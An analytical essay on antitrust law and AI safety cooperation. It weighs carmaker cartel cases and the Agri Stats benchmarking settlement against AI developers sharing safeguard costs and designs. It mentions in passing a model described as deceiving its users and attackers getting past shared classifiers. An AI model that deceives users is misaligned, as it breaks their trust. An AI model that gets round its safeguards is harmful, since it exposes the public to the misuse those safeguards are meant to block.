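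States, cities and individuals also sued the carmakers, asking among other things that they fit pollution controls to cars already on the road. Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976) summarises the Ninth Circuit's decision against 22 states and other plaintiffs. The plaintiffs had conceded that the alleged violation was over and that the remaining harm was "environmental, not economic in the antitrust sense", and the court held that antitrust law offered no remedy for it. Real had reached the same conclusion, calling the lawsuits an attempt to "squeeze a nuisance body into an antitrust form". People harmed by a dangerous AI model might face the same obstacle if they sued its developer for conspiring to weaken safeguards.

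### Tanks, fluid and clean exhaust in Europe

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million for a cartel in diesel exhaust cleaning. Unlike the 1969 decree, this decision includes a finding of illegality. The companies settled, which under the Commission's procedure required them to admit taking part.

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Many diesel cars reduce these gases by injecting AdBlue, a solution of urea, into the exhaust, where it helps turn them into nitrogen and water. Using more fluid can remove more of the gases but empties the AdBlue tank sooner. The invented figures below show the trade-off.

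| Fluid used per 1,000 km | Distance on a 16-litre tank | Tank needed to drive 16,000 km |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 litre | 16,000 km | 16 litres |
| 1.5 litres | about 10,700 km | 24 litres |
| 2 litres | 8,000 km | 32 litres |

Companies that agree on a 16-litre tank and 16,000 km between refills have also agreed to use about a litre per 1,000 km. This limits how well their cars can clean exhaust, even if nobody has mentioned nitrogen oxides.

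The Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, regularly discussed the technology at technical meetings between 2009 and 2014. They agreed on tank sizes and the distance between refills, reached a common understanding of average fluid consumption, and exchanged sensitive information about all three. This removed their uncertainty about whether any of them would use existing technology to clean exhaust better than the law required.

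The Commission treated the conduct as a restriction by object, specifically a limit on technical development. It had to show what the arrangement was meant to do in its market setting, but not that any car had polluted more as a result. Because this was its first cartel decision based only on technical development, without price-fixing or market-sharing, it reduced the fines by 20 percent. It fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler, which had reported the cartel, avoided a fine of about €727 million.

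The Commission had also charged the companies with coordinating on particle filters for petrol cars, but its final decision covers only the AdBlue systems. It did not find that the companies had coordinated on the illegal software Volkswagen used to cheat in emissions tests.

The Commission also told the companies which parts of their cooperation raised no concern. They could standardise the filler opening of the AdBlue tank, discuss quality standards for the fluid, and jointly develop a software platform for controlling its dose. These forms of cooperation made the technology easier to use without limiting how well any company's cars could clean their exhaust.

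The decision is probably the closest precedent for an exchange of capability costs. Fluid consumption is a running cost of a safeguard, like the computing overhead of a classifier. If A, B and C agreed that screening should add no more than 1 percent to the cost of a request, they would limit how thoroughly each could screen, just as the tank sizes limited cleaning. Comparing past overheads without agreeing on a limit would be less serious, but the Commission would want to know whether each developer learned from the comparison that the others had no plans to do better.

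### An agreement to keep quiet about recycling

On April 1, 2025, the Commission fined 15 carmakers and their European trade association about €458 million for a cartel over the recycling of old cars. It found that the cartel had lasted from 2002 to 2017. Mercedes-Benz also took part but was not fined because it revealed the cartel. All the companies admitted their involvement and settled.

The carmakers had agreed not to pay dismantling companies for processing old cars, reasoning that the dismantlers could make enough money from the scrap. They had also shared with each other commercially sensitive details of their individual contracts with dismantlers. A dismantler's fee is a cost to the carmaker but also the price the dismantler charges, so sharing it raises the same problem as sharing the salaries of safety researchers.

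Second, they agreed not to advertise how much of a car could be recycled, recovered or reused, or how much recycled material their new cars contained. According to the Commission, they wanted to prevent buyers from considering recycling when choosing a car, which could have pushed the companies to do more than the law required. The trade association organised meetings and contacts between the companies. As in the 2021 case, the Commission treated this as a restriction by object.

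This second agreement could harm competition even if no company made its cars less recyclable, because it kept buyers from rewarding the more recyclable ones. AI developers could harm competition in the same way by agreeing not to publish comparisons of how often their models deceive users. Each developer could keep improving its model but would win few customers by doing so, and the improvements would probably slow down.

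The quarterly calls between A, B and C come uncomfortably close to this. The companies keep their safety percentages from customers. This does not break antitrust law if each company does so for its own reasons, but if they have promised one another to keep the figures private, a court could see the promise as a separate restraint, and a worse one than the exchange.

### Engineers and the dangers of competition

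The defendants in these cases were suspected of doing too little for the public, whereas the defendant in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) argued that it was protecting the public. The society's code of ethics forbade its members to bid against one another on price. A client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee, and could approach another if they failed to agree.

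The society argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners, making bridges and buildings dangerous. Without deciding whether this was true, the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act rests on a judgement by Congress that competition produces better goods and services as well as lower prices, and that courts may not make exceptions because they think competition is bad for a particular industry. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the Court's description of the defence as a "frontal assault" on the statute's basic policy. The government did not need an elaborate study of the market, because the ban plainly stopped clients from comparing prices. The Court upheld an order against the ban.

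The ruling leaves room for other safety arguments. The justices accepted that a professional code can promote competition, and that a rule against deceptive bids might be lawful. In *Allied Tube* (1988), which concerned a fire-safety code for electrical wiring, the Court recognised that private safety standards can benefit competition if experts set them on their merits and the process keeps out companies with an interest in blocking competitors. The defendant had packed a meeting to keep a rival's plastic pipe out of the code.

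Suppose A, B and C develop a common test for whether a model leaks customers' data. They can argue that the test benefits competition by helping buyers compare models and choose the safest. If they agree that no one will release a model before June because racing is dangerous, they are making the engineers' argument that competition itself is unsafe. An exchange of cost figures could resemble either case. The companies could defend it as a way to find cheaper safeguards, but not as a way to relieve the competitive pressure to cut safeguards.

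The strongest safety reason for exchanging figures may be to reassure each developer that its rivals aren't cutting safeguards that customers ignore. Such reassurance is hard to describe as a benefit to competition, since its purpose is to relieve competitive pressure. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient toward AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mainly on people outside any transaction. But the engineers' bridges could also have harmed strangers, so a court would have to rely mostly on the difference in scale.

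### The lawsuit over slowing AI development

On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. They want to represent paying users of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini nationwide. Their central claim is that the companies agreed to slow AI development and thereby reduced the value of the subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press).

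Most of the alleged coordination took place in public. On September 12 Amodei published the essay that proposed pacing the frontier, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed agreement the same day. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement, signed by senior employees of several developers, that mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a worldwide effort. The plaintiffs complain that the companies took a "shortcut" by agreeing among themselves. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

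To win, the plaintiffs must prove that the companies made an agreement and didn't just hold similar opinions, that the agreement unreasonably restrained competition, and that it injured subscribers. As Felstead warns, the court could apply the per se rule to condemn a bare agreement to develop less. But executives who publicly support an idea haven't necessarily promised to carry it out. The same-day replies suggest a real agreement, though the lack of reported terms, such as a speed limit or a date, makes the exchange look more like a debate.

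The companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment. Amodei had written earlier that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which the plaintiffs could present as an admission of legal risk. Altman had replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no reports of a formal answer from the companies or a ruling on the merits, so the claims in the complaint remain allegations.

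### Cost figures as evidence

An exchange of safety cost figures could give plaintiffs in such a case evidence that public statements don't provide. Suppose the research heads of A, B and C hold their quarterly calls before and after their chief executives endorse a slowdown. Within two quarters, the share of computing power devoted to safety rises from 8, 5 and 3 percent to 12 percent at all three companies. The plaintiffs would argue that the companies had agreed on 12 percent and used the calls to check on each other.

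The defendants could reasonably reply that a serious accident might have persuaded all three to spend more, and that 12 percent might be what a sensible company spends after one. But C has quadrupled the share it spends on safety, which could be a costly mistake unless A and B also spend more. Courts often treat conduct as a sign of agreement if it makes sense only when rivals do the same. If C's research head had announced the increase to the others before C's board approved it, the innocent explanation would be much harder to believe.

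If the extra computing power was diverted from capability research, the safety figures would also roughly measure the slowdown. Figures on delayed launches would be even more damaging because they would measure it directly.

The plaintiffs could also use figures on how much a safeguard reduced a model's capability to estimate their losses. If A told B that a safeguard had lowered its model's test scores by 7 percent, the plaintiffs' economist could start from A's number when calculating how much less the subscription was worth.

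The figures might help the defendants instead. If the safety shares stayed at 8, 5 and 3 percent after September, that would be some evidence that nobody had carried out an agreement. Records showing that the companies used the data only to find cheaper classifiers would help too. But the companies could not choose which records to preserve, because the plaintiffs could demand the spreadsheets, the notes and the emails in which executives discussed them.

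Felstead notes a similar difficulty with formal pauses. The features that would make a pause work, including commitments and verification, would also help prove an agreement. Audited and promptly shared cost figures have this problem on a smaller scale. Plaintiffs could also cite falling figures to support a claim that the developers had weakened safety together, as in the smog case, or rising figures to support a claim that they had slowed the product together.

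### Is AI safety like exhaust cleaning?

AI developers most resemble the carmakers in the smog case in their incentives. Both car exhaust and AI models can injure people who never bought the product, and buyers may not pay much to protect them. Safeguards can also make the product worse. The trial court noted that emission controls sometimes conflicted with fuel efficiency, which is roughly comparable to safeguards reducing an AI model's capabilities. In both industries, regulators depend heavily on companies to tell them what is technically possible, so a developer that reveals an effective classifier with a 1 percent overhead makes it harder for its rivals to claim that screening is too expensive.

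Carmakers and AI developers differ much more in what they can measure. Engineers can measure nitrogen oxides in milligrams per kilometre and a tank's capacity in litres. Volkswagen's cheating shows that companies can manipulate even a settled measure, but investigators could retest the cars and find the discrepancy. Developers have no comparable unit for the risk that a model will help someone build a weapon. The percentage of spending that goes to safety might rise while the model becomes more dangerous, so a court would have trouble telling whether an exchange had made AI more or less safe. Developers would also find it harder to agree on an exact level of safety, though not on a ceiling for spending or overhead.

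European carmakers also had to meet a legal minimum standard. From 2014, new types of diesel car could emit no more than 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre in the official test. The Commission could therefore describe the cartel as an understanding not to do better than the law required. AI developers have legal duties too, especially in Europe, but few of those duties set a numerical standard. Without one, plaintiffs would have to prove the level of safety that competition would have produced, which is much harder. Rivals that coordinated to reduce safety could also reduce it further before they broke any other law.

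Harm to third parties does not clearly distinguish AI from smog, which harms them too. But smog builds up over years, and regulators can tighten the standard as they learn, while a single AI accident might be too large to correct afterwards. That makes coordination to lower safety standards more dangerous and cooperation to improve safety more valuable, but antitrust courts may not give either point much weight. The Ninth Circuit would not use antitrust law to repair environmental harm, and the Supreme Court would not let the engineers use public safety to excuse a restraint of trade. The first decision concerned remedies and the second a defence, so neither settles how a court would treat AI, but both left the protection of third parties mainly to other laws.

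The carmakers were also accused of delaying a safeguard, whereas the AI developers were accused of delaying a product so that safeguards could catch up. A court could distinguish the cases on this basis if it accepted that a safer model is a better product for customers. It would accept this more readily for a model that deceives its own users, like GPT-6.1 Astra, than for one that mainly endangers people who don't use it.

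## Benchmarking safety costs through averages, third parties and publication

If A, B and C only want to find out whether they are wasting money, they may not need to see one another's figures. They could send their figures to an accountant who returns an average, publish them, or report them to someone who keeps them secret.

### What a developer could learn from a benchmark

Suppose developer A spends $80 million a year screening requests, and a benchmark shows that developers with similar traffic spend $30 million on average. If their classifiers block as many attacks as A's and refuse no more harmless requests, A could save up to $50 million a year without making its model less safe, and could spend the money on safeguards it has neglected. Courts can count such savings as a benefit to competition, since lower costs tend to help customers.

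The comparison helps only if the benchmark includes results as well as costs, because costs alone would make weak safeguards look efficient. If the other classifiers block 60 percent of attacks and A's blocks 95 percent, their lower spending is no evidence that A is wasteful. Even a good benchmark would show A only that cheaper screening exists, not how to build it.

A developer that falls below a benchmark might also be embarrassed into spending more. The safety shares of A, B and C are 8, 5 and 3 percent, so the average is about 5.3 percent. C's safety researchers could take that number to their board and ask for a larger budget. But outsiders can't embarrass C if they see only the average. A also learns that it could cut its share by a third and still match the average. Nobody can tell in advance whether C would raise its spending more readily than A would cut.

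### Average costs in the flooring trade

The most favourable precedent for such a benchmark is *Maple Flooring* (1925), in which the U.S. Supreme Court considered a trade association of 22 companies that made about 70 percent of the country's maple, beech and birch flooring. The association calculated the average cost of each type of flooring and sent the results to its members. It estimated the cost of rough lumber from five to ten sales, collected manufacturing costs by questionnaire, and had selected mills measure how much wood they lost in milling.

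One load of lumber yields several grades of flooring, so the association also had to divide the total cost among them. The government objected that this division was arbitrary and could become a cover for price-fixing. A developer that divides the cost of a training run between safety and usefulness would face the same objection.

The government's larger worry was that members could turn the average into a common price. The association also gave them a booklet of freight rates, so a member could add freight and a standard profit to the average cost and quote the same price as everyone else. Earlier associations of flooring makers had adopted a plan for a minimum price of cost plus 10 percent, though the defendants maintained that they had never carried it out.

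The Court agreed that an arrangement to use the figures in this way would be illegal, but it found no evidence of one. Members' prices were usually lower than those of companies outside the association. The Court held that competitors may openly collect and share average costs, past prices and stocks if they don't try to agree on prices or output or otherwise restrain competition.

The association helped its case by publishing its sales statistics, which covered only completed transactions, in trade journals that 90 to 95 percent of its members' customers read. It had also stopped printing each mill's identifying number in July 1923, about four months after the government sued. Four years before the ruling, in *American Column & Lumber* (1921), the Court had condemned an exchange in which lumber companies gave minute details of their business to an expert they jointly employed and let competitors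 inspect their books.

A, B and C could copy most of what the flooring association did, but an average of three companies reveals much more about each one than an average of 22. The defendants also conceded that sharing cost and price data would tend to make prices more uniform. If a safety benchmark made spending more uniform, A might cut its share while C raised its own.

### What the meat processors shared

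Agri Stats, the company in the settlement where the DOJ set out its views on information exchange, offered benchmarking on a far larger scale. The complaint by the DOJ and six states, reprinted in the Federal Register (2026), alleges that its subscribers produced at least 90 percent of the country's chickens raised for meat and, while Agri Stats covered those markets, at least 80 percent of the pork and about 90 percent of the turkey.

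Agri Stats took data directly from processors' accounting systems, including feed and housing costs, wage rates, overtime, production line speeds, and the customer and price for each sale. It audited the data, converted it to common measures and returned it in reports hundreds of pages long, often with a row for each facility. Under its "give-to-get" policy, a processor had to submit complete data for all its facilities to receive the reports.

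The reports also gave processors advance notice of one another's output. Young breeding hens begin to lay about six months after a processor places them on a farm, so a processor has to place more of them well before it expands. Agri Stats reported these placements. In 2009 the chief executive of Sanderson Farms told investors that it made no sense to increase production, because Agri Stats' data showed that nobody else was going to. Rivals' safety budgets would give a developer similar notice.

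The complaint contains fewer examples of processors acting on cost data than on price and output data. The DOJ explains that processors could use one another's costs to detect trends in output and inform their own pricing. Agri Stats also ranked processors by profit margin. Some processors based executives' bonuses on how their margins compared with competitors', which gave those executives less reason to cut prices and sell more.

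Agri Stats left company names off the rows of its reports but usually listed the participants at the front. Tyson employees met regularly to work out which row belonged to which company. A Tyson director said the company could identify a facility on one page and then find its figures elsewhere, because Agri Stats often printed numbers to four decimal places. A rival that saw an anonymous overhead of 23.7 percent in an AI benchmark might similarly recognise it from Anthropic's paper on its first classifiers.

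### The effect on prices

Marc Rysman, the government's economic expert, examined what processors did after Agri Stats showed them that their prices were unusually low or high. In a competitive market, low prices should rise about as often as high prices fall. He found that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price that looked low as to cut one that looked high.

Agri Stats suspended its pork and turkey reports in 2019 in response to private lawsuits, so Rysman could also compare prices before and after. Allowing for other influences, he found that pork prices fell by up to 14.7 percent and turkey prices by up to 13.6 percent. Bacon prices rose by more than 20 percent after a separate bacon programme started and fell by about 8.6 percent after it stopped.

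The bacon result is probably the most persuasive, because prices moved in opposite directions when reporting began and ended. The lawsuits could have made pork and turkey processors more careful about pricing even if the reports had continued. Rysman was also working for one side, and no trial tested his estimates. For AI developers, the main difficulty is that Agri Stats suspended its price and cost reports together, so the fall in pork prices doesn't show what exchanging only cost figures would have done.

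Rysman's first method would be useful for a safety benchmark. If developers with above-average safety spending cut it about as often as those below average raised it, the benchmark would seem harmless. If the cuts were twice as common as the increases, the benchmark would probably be lowering safety. With a handful of developers, a regulator would need several years of data to tell the difference, unless it could examine spending on many separate safeguards.

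### Ordinary benchmarking?

Agri Stats denies the allegations and has not admitted wrongdoing, according to RFD-TV's *Agri Stats and the Future of Agricultural Data Sharing*. Its president, Eric Scholer, argued in a statement quoted in Farm Policy News' *DOJ Reaches Settlement with Agri Stats Over Meat Price-Fixing* (2026) that the reports had helped chicken producers expand production and reduce costs. If he is right, the reports did what benchmarking is supposed to do, and the DOJ is wrong that they held output down.

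Judges have disagreed about how much weight to give this defence. In *In re Turkey Antitrust Litigation*, decided in July 2026 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, Judge Harjani found the averages in Agri Stats' price reports far more like those in *Maple Flooring* than like the direct exchanges between box makers in *Container*. But the buyers had devoted only five pages of a 60-page brief to this claim, and the judge added that other exchanges of Agri Stats data might still prove harmful. He distinguished the case from a pork case in which processors had identified an estimated 60 percent of the anonymous entries they tried to decode.

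In the DOJ's own case, Judge John Tunheim refused in February to rule for Agri Stats without a trial. He found that "numerous fact issues remain" about whether its contracts with processors had harmed competition, according to MLex's *Agri Stats' motion for summary judgment in US DOJ information-sharing suit denied* (2026). Agri Stats and the government settled in May, so no court has decided whether the company broke the law.

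### The settlement

The settlement allows benchmarking to continue but removes most of the detail.

| | Before | Under the settlement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prices | Reports that ranked each processor's prices | No sales reports |
| Production, costs and pay | Often a row for each facility | Averages for the industry or for each quartile, with limited exceptions |
| Participants | Usually a list of companies and facilities | No names, number of participants or rankings |
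| Age of data | 6 to 13 days in weekly reports, 30 to 60 in monthly ones | At least 45 days on average, and 90 days after a production decision |
| Access | Processors only | Most reports on sale to anyone |

The age limit changes little for the monthly reports, which already used data about 45 days old on average. Its main effect is to end the weekly reports.

The judgment lasts ten years, and a monitor chosen by the DOJ will check compliance for up to seven. The case concerned most of the country's chicken, pork and turkey, but Agri Stats agreed to pay the states only $350,000, according to the order published by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office.

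As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have approved the DOJ's settlement with Agri Stats. On May 18 it approved an interim order that requires the company to follow the settlement's terms while the review continues. The judge has to decide whether the settlement is in the public interest after a 60-day public comment period, which began in June.

Reports that a judge approved an Agri Stats settlement in September are about private lawsuits. *US judge approves Agri Stats settlement, finds value in behavioral changes* (Vickers, 2026) describes a no-cash settlement with chicken consumers, and MLex's *Agri Stats settlement ends direct purchasers’ US pork price-fixing claims* covers a settlement with companies that bought pork.

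### Would an AI average hide anything?

The health care statements that the DOJ and FTC withdrew in 2023 set stricter conditions for their safety zone. A third party had to run the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. Each statistic needed at least five contributors, with none accounting for more than 25 percent of it by weight, and the results could not let anyone identify a particular contributor's figures. The safety zone no longer exists, but its conditions are still a useful test.

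Suppose five developers spend 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 on safety, in units that add up to 100. There are enough contributors, but the largest accounts for too much of the total, at 40 percent. Excluding that developer would make the problem worse, because only four would remain and the one that spends 25 would account for 42 percent of the new total.

The same budgets pass the tests in the Agri Stats settlement. One of those tests applies to Express Markets, an Agri Stats subsidiary that may continue to sell price reports to the public.

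| Test | Minimum number of companies | Largest share allowed | Do the five budgets pass? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withdrawn safety zone | 5 | 25% | No |
| New product categories at Express Markets | 5 | 50% | Yes |
| Agri Stats figures that cover at least half of a meat segment's sales | 3 | 70% | Yes |

The 70 percent limit still allows rivals to infer a lot. Suppose three developers spend 70, 20 and 10. The one that spends 20 can subtract its own budget from the total of 100 and learn that the other two spend 80 together. If it knows that one of them is small, it can estimate the largest budget at 80, which is only 14 percent too high.

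Developers could stay within the 25 percent limit by averaging percentages instead of budgets. If five developers each report the percentage of their spending that goes to safety and the collector takes a simple average, each has a weight of 20 percent regardless of its size. But rivals could still try to work out each developer's percentage.

A, B and C could each easily use their average of about 5.33 percent to work out the combined share of the other two. The three shares add up to 16 percent, so C can subtract its own 3 percent and learn that A's and B's add up to 13 percent. If C has read in a newspaper that A's share is about 8 percent, it can infer that B's is about 5 percent. The collector could make this harder by rounding the average to 5 percent, because C would then know only that A's and B's shares add up to between 10.5 and 13.5 percent.

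Changes in membership can also reveal a company's figure. Suppose five developers average 6 percent, and the average rises to 7 percent when a sixth joins. The total has risen from 30 to 42, so if the first five haven't changed their shares, the newcomer's is 12 percent. Hiding the number of participants, as the Agri Stats settlement requires, would help in an industry with dozens of companies, but rivals could probably guess the number of frontier developers.

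An average also hides the costs of the best performers, which an inefficient developer would most like to know. Averages for each quartile would reveal more, but the Agri Stats settlement requires at least three processing complexes in each quartile, so a report needs at least twelve complexes. By most counts, there are fewer than twelve frontier developers. Three developers, A, B and C, could reach twelve by reporting on four models each, but if the lowest-cost quartile consisted of three of A's models, B and C would see an average of A's costs alone.

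### Why 45 days is too short

Under the settlement, Agri Stats can't report February's data until April 1, when it is 32 to 59 days old. Meat prices can change considerably in that time, but a safety budget set once a year may not change at all.

Suppose A decides in December how much to spend on safety in the next calendar year. On March 1, B sees A's spending for January. The data is about 45 days old on average, but A's budget has ten months left, so B has learned about A's plans as well as its past spending. The settlement's 90-day rule for production decisions wouldn't prevent this, since a decision made in early December is 90 days old by early March. Even if B had to wait three months for the data, the minimum under the withdrawn safety zone, most of the year would still be ahead.

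The collector would have to withhold annual budget figures at least until the year had ended, and even then last year's budget might predict the next one. Figures for computing power that a developer reallocates every month would need a much shorter delay.

A longer delay doesn't always make an exchange safer. In the earlier examples, with a 20 percent chance of upheaval each quarter, two developers could keep safety low despite a four-quarter delay, but they could keep it high only with a delay of two quarters or less. A delay of three or four quarters would therefore prevent useful reassurance while still allowing harmful coordination. A collector would have to consider both effects when choosing a delay.

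### Four ways to pass on the figures

The same figure can carry very different risks depending on who receives it.

| Channel | Who sees A's own figure | What customers see | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct exchange | B and C | Nothing | Rivals coordinate |
| Independent collector | The collector | Averages, if the collector shares them | Rivals decode the averages or the collector leaks |
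| Publication | Everyone | A's figure | Rivals signal to one another |
| Confidential report | A regulator or evaluator | Usually nothing | The recipient passes information between rivals |

Direct exchange is the riskiest method because it gives executives each other's figures and a chance to discuss them. The flooring makers' lawyers had advised the association that future prices were not a proper subject for discussion, but several witnesses admitted that members who came to the meetings sometimes discussed future prices outside them. The research heads of A, B and C could likewise find it hard to keep a call about last quarter from turning to the next quarter.

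An independent collector can keep the executives apart and still pass information between their companies. Agri Stats was independent of the processors, but the complaint says that in 2016 Cargill asked its Agri Stats account manager about complaints that its ground turkey was too expensive. According to the complaint, the manager replied with how many cents Cargill's prices were above or below other suppliers' at three named grocery chains. Agri Stats employees often advised several competing processors at once.

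A collector of safety figures should avoid giving advice. Agri Stats showed processors how much more they could earn by charging the average price. Suppose developer A spends $800 million on safety, or 8 percent of a $10 billion total. A collector that followed Agri Stats' example would tell A that it could save about $267 million by moving to the average of 5.3 percent, which would encourage it to cut safety spending.

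In the turkey case, Judge Harjani rejected a theory that Agri Stats had organised an agreement among the processors. He found no evidence that it had instructed them to raise prices or assured them that their competitors would. If a collector told developer A that developers B and C would stay at 5 percent as long as A did, a plaintiff would have the kind of evidence missing in that case.

### Publishing the figures

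Publication removes the secrecy that most concerns enforcers. In the Justice Department's announcement of the settlement, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of its Antitrust Division, called it a red flag when companies give their closest competitors information they consider too sensitive for the wider market. A developer that publishes a figure on its own initiative also hasn't agreed to anything with its rivals, although developers that decide together to publish might have.

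Customers can use cost figures to bargain. If developer A claims that its safeguards justify a 10 percent surcharge, a customer that knows they add only 1 percent to A's costs can refuse to pay it. Customers can also ask why A spends less than developer B on protecting their data. Both uses require A's own figure, which a rival would also need to monitor A. An anonymous average would protect A's secrets but would not help customers choose between A and B.

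Rivals can also use public statements to signal to each other. The Sanderson Farms executive was speaking to investors, but competitors could listen too. A developer that reports last year's safety spending gives customers useful information. If it announces that it will cut its safety share to 5 percent next year provided others show similar "discipline", it is mainly addressing its rivals. Enforcers would care about that difference even if both statements were on the same public web page.

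The American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* criticises the settlement on similar grounds, objecting that Agri Stats could evade the restrictions by posting sensitive information on a public website. The group campaigns for stronger antitrust enforcement. Its concern is reasonable if processors would understand the details better than buyers would. Publication is less likely to favour rivals when the figures come with an explanation ordinary customers can follow.

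Companies can also distort a public benchmark together. In June 2026 the Justice Department (2026) and 17 states sued egg producers including Cal-Maine Foods, alleging that they manipulated a benchmark to raise egg prices. AI developers would be more likely to exaggerate their safety spending, for instance by all deciding to count content moderation as a safety cost. This accounting change would make customers think the industry had become safer even if it had not.

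### Confidential reports and embedded evaluators

A regulator that received every developer's figures in confidence could compare them without letting rivals see them. It could privately ask C why it spends so little, or B how it gets the same protection as A for less money. Each developer would do best to report alone, to avoid the problem with the carmakers' joint statements in the smog case.

Outside evaluators who work within the companies could do something similar. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access like that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. These evaluators can publish independently,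 but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Redactions can keep sensitive overhead or budget figures from rivals, but a developer could also use them to hide how little it spends. An evaluator can limit this problem by publishing its judgement of whether the safeguards have enough resources, without giving the amounts.

METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might learn cost figures from two direct competitors. If its staff told one company that the other ran its classifiers for half as much, they would be passing on competitively sensitive information, even if they meant only to help. METR could assign separate staff to each company and forbid the two groups to discuss costs, but then neither company would learn from the other's efficiency.

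An evaluator could still reassure developers that their rivals weren't cutting safeguards. It could announce when any developer had reduced its safety effort by more than, say, a tenth, and reveal nothing about increases. Developers would then learn of cuts, but those trying to keep safety low could not use the announcements to catch a rival that had raised its effort. The evaluator would need a measure of effort that didn't count efficiency gains as cuts, or it would penalise a developer for finding a cheaper classifier.

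## How sharing safeguard designs differs from sharing their costs

Suppose an evaluator working inside companies B and C sees that B screens requests at half C's cost. C's engineers would gain little from hearing B's figure, because they need B's classifier or at least a description of how it works.

A developer that learns how a rival's safeguard works can build something safer, while one that receives a cost figure mainly learns what the rival has done or is going to do. When Anthropic published the design of its newer classifiers, competitors could read how the probe works and train a similar one for their own models. A competitor that knew only that Anthropic's screening added 1 percent to the cost of running a model would have learned that cheap screening was possible, but not how to do it. It would also have learned a little about how low Anthropic could set its prices.

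### Designs that reveal costs or plans

A rival can sometimes work out a safeguard's cost from its design, so the two kinds of sharing overlap. The computing power a language model needs to process a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters it activates. Suppose developer A tells developer B that it screens every token with a classifier of 2 billion parameters. If B guesses that A's main model activates 100 billion, it can estimate that the classifier adds about 2 percent to the computing power A uses per token.

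If A also discloses the overhead, B can calculate the approximate size of A's main model instead of guessing. B divides the classifier's size, 2 billion, by the overhead, 0.02, and gets 100 billion, a figure developers rarely publish. A can avoid revealing it by explaining how to train the classifier without giving the size of the one it runs.

A design can also reveal a future product. If A asks B for help with a safeguard against imitating people's voices, B may guess that A is about to launch a voice product. A could wait until launch to ask, but its safeguard might then be worse on the first day.

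Sharing designs can discourage developers from inventing them. The DOJ has warned that companies invest less in improvements that rivals copy quickly, and this concern applies more strongly to designs than to costs. Suppose a safeguard costs A $10 million to develop and brings in $15 million in extra profit if only A has it, but $6 million if B and C copy it at once. A will develop the safeguard if it can keep the design to itself, but not if it has to share it. The discouragement is greatest for safeguards that win customers. A would lose little commercial advantage by sharing a better way to screen requests about chemical weapons, because few customers choose a model for that.

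### Judging a design without a rival's costs

B can't sensibly adopt a safeguard without knowing how much the safeguard would reduce its model's usefulness. Anthropic's early prototype, which refused about 44 percent of traffic, would have looked excellent to anyone who saw only how many attacks it stopped. A useful description of a design therefore includes some cost information.

A developer deciding whether to adopt a rival's safeguard needs to know what the safeguard would cost it, and the rival's overhead is a poor guide to that unless the two companies have similar models and customers. They would do better to measure the overhead on an open model, which anyone can download and run. The developer can repeat the measurement and adjust it for its own model, and neither company has to disclose what it pays for chips or how long its customers' requests are.

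A classifier that rarely blocks harmless test questions might block many harmless questions from customers, who write about things the test's designers didn't think of. A could tell B that its classifier wrongly blocked fewer than 0.1 percent of real requests. That is enough for B to know that the method works at scale, and the exact rate would probably not change what B does next.

### The same weakness everywhere

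If A, B and C all install the same classifier, an attacker who finds a way past it can use the same method on all three. Suppose any classifier misses 5 percent of attacks. One in 20 attacks would then get past all three companies if they share a classifier, compared with one in 8,000 if they use different classifiers with unrelated weaknesses.

The risk that shared safeguards will fail together matters most when several failures at once would be much worse than one, as when models could attack a power grid. But someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one model to give them. If an attack has a 5 percent chance of getting past any one classifier, it has about a 14 percent chance of getting past at least one of three classifiers that fail independently, compared with 5 percent if all three developers use the same one. Sharing a good design could therefore make weapons screening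 safer even though it makes the industry more uniform.

In practice, attackers would change these odds by working harder to beat a classifier that guards three products. But developers also differ in how well they screen out attacks. If C's own classifier misses 40 percent of attacks, C probably gains far more from A's design than the public loses from less variety among classifiers.

Companies can also use shared designs to hold safety back, as the carmakers in the smog case allegedly did without exchanging cost figures. An expert polled by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned of a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". A, B and C can reduce this danger by leaving each company free to install a shared safeguard early, improve it or use something else.

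### A test for each figure

Before sharing a figure, a developer could ask whether leaving it out or giving a range instead would harm the recipient's safety work. The table applies this test to information that A might give B about a classifier and the team behind it.

| Information from A | What B can do with it | What B learns about A | Result of the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The classifier's method | Build or improve its own classifier | What kind of screening A uses | Share |
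| Error rate on a public test | Decide whether to try the method, and check its own version | How well A's method performs | Share the exact figure |
| Overhead on a common open model | Estimate the overhead on its own model | Little about A's business | Share the exact figure |
| Overhead in a live product | Confirm that the method works at scale | A's running costs and perhaps its next price | Give a range |
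| Size of the safety team | Very little technical work | A's priorities and hiring | Remove |
| Next year's safety budget | Match A's plans or anticipate them | Whether A will cut or raise its effort | Remove |

The right range to share depends on the decision B has to make. Suppose B will adopt a classifier if the overhead is below 5 percent, and A's live overhead is 1.2 percent. If A says only that its overhead is below 5 percent, B will make the same decision as it would with the exact figure. But if B knows that A's model costs $4.00 per million tokens to run, it can work out from the exact figure that screening costs A about 5 cents per million tokens. From the range, it can work out only that screening costs less than 20 cents.

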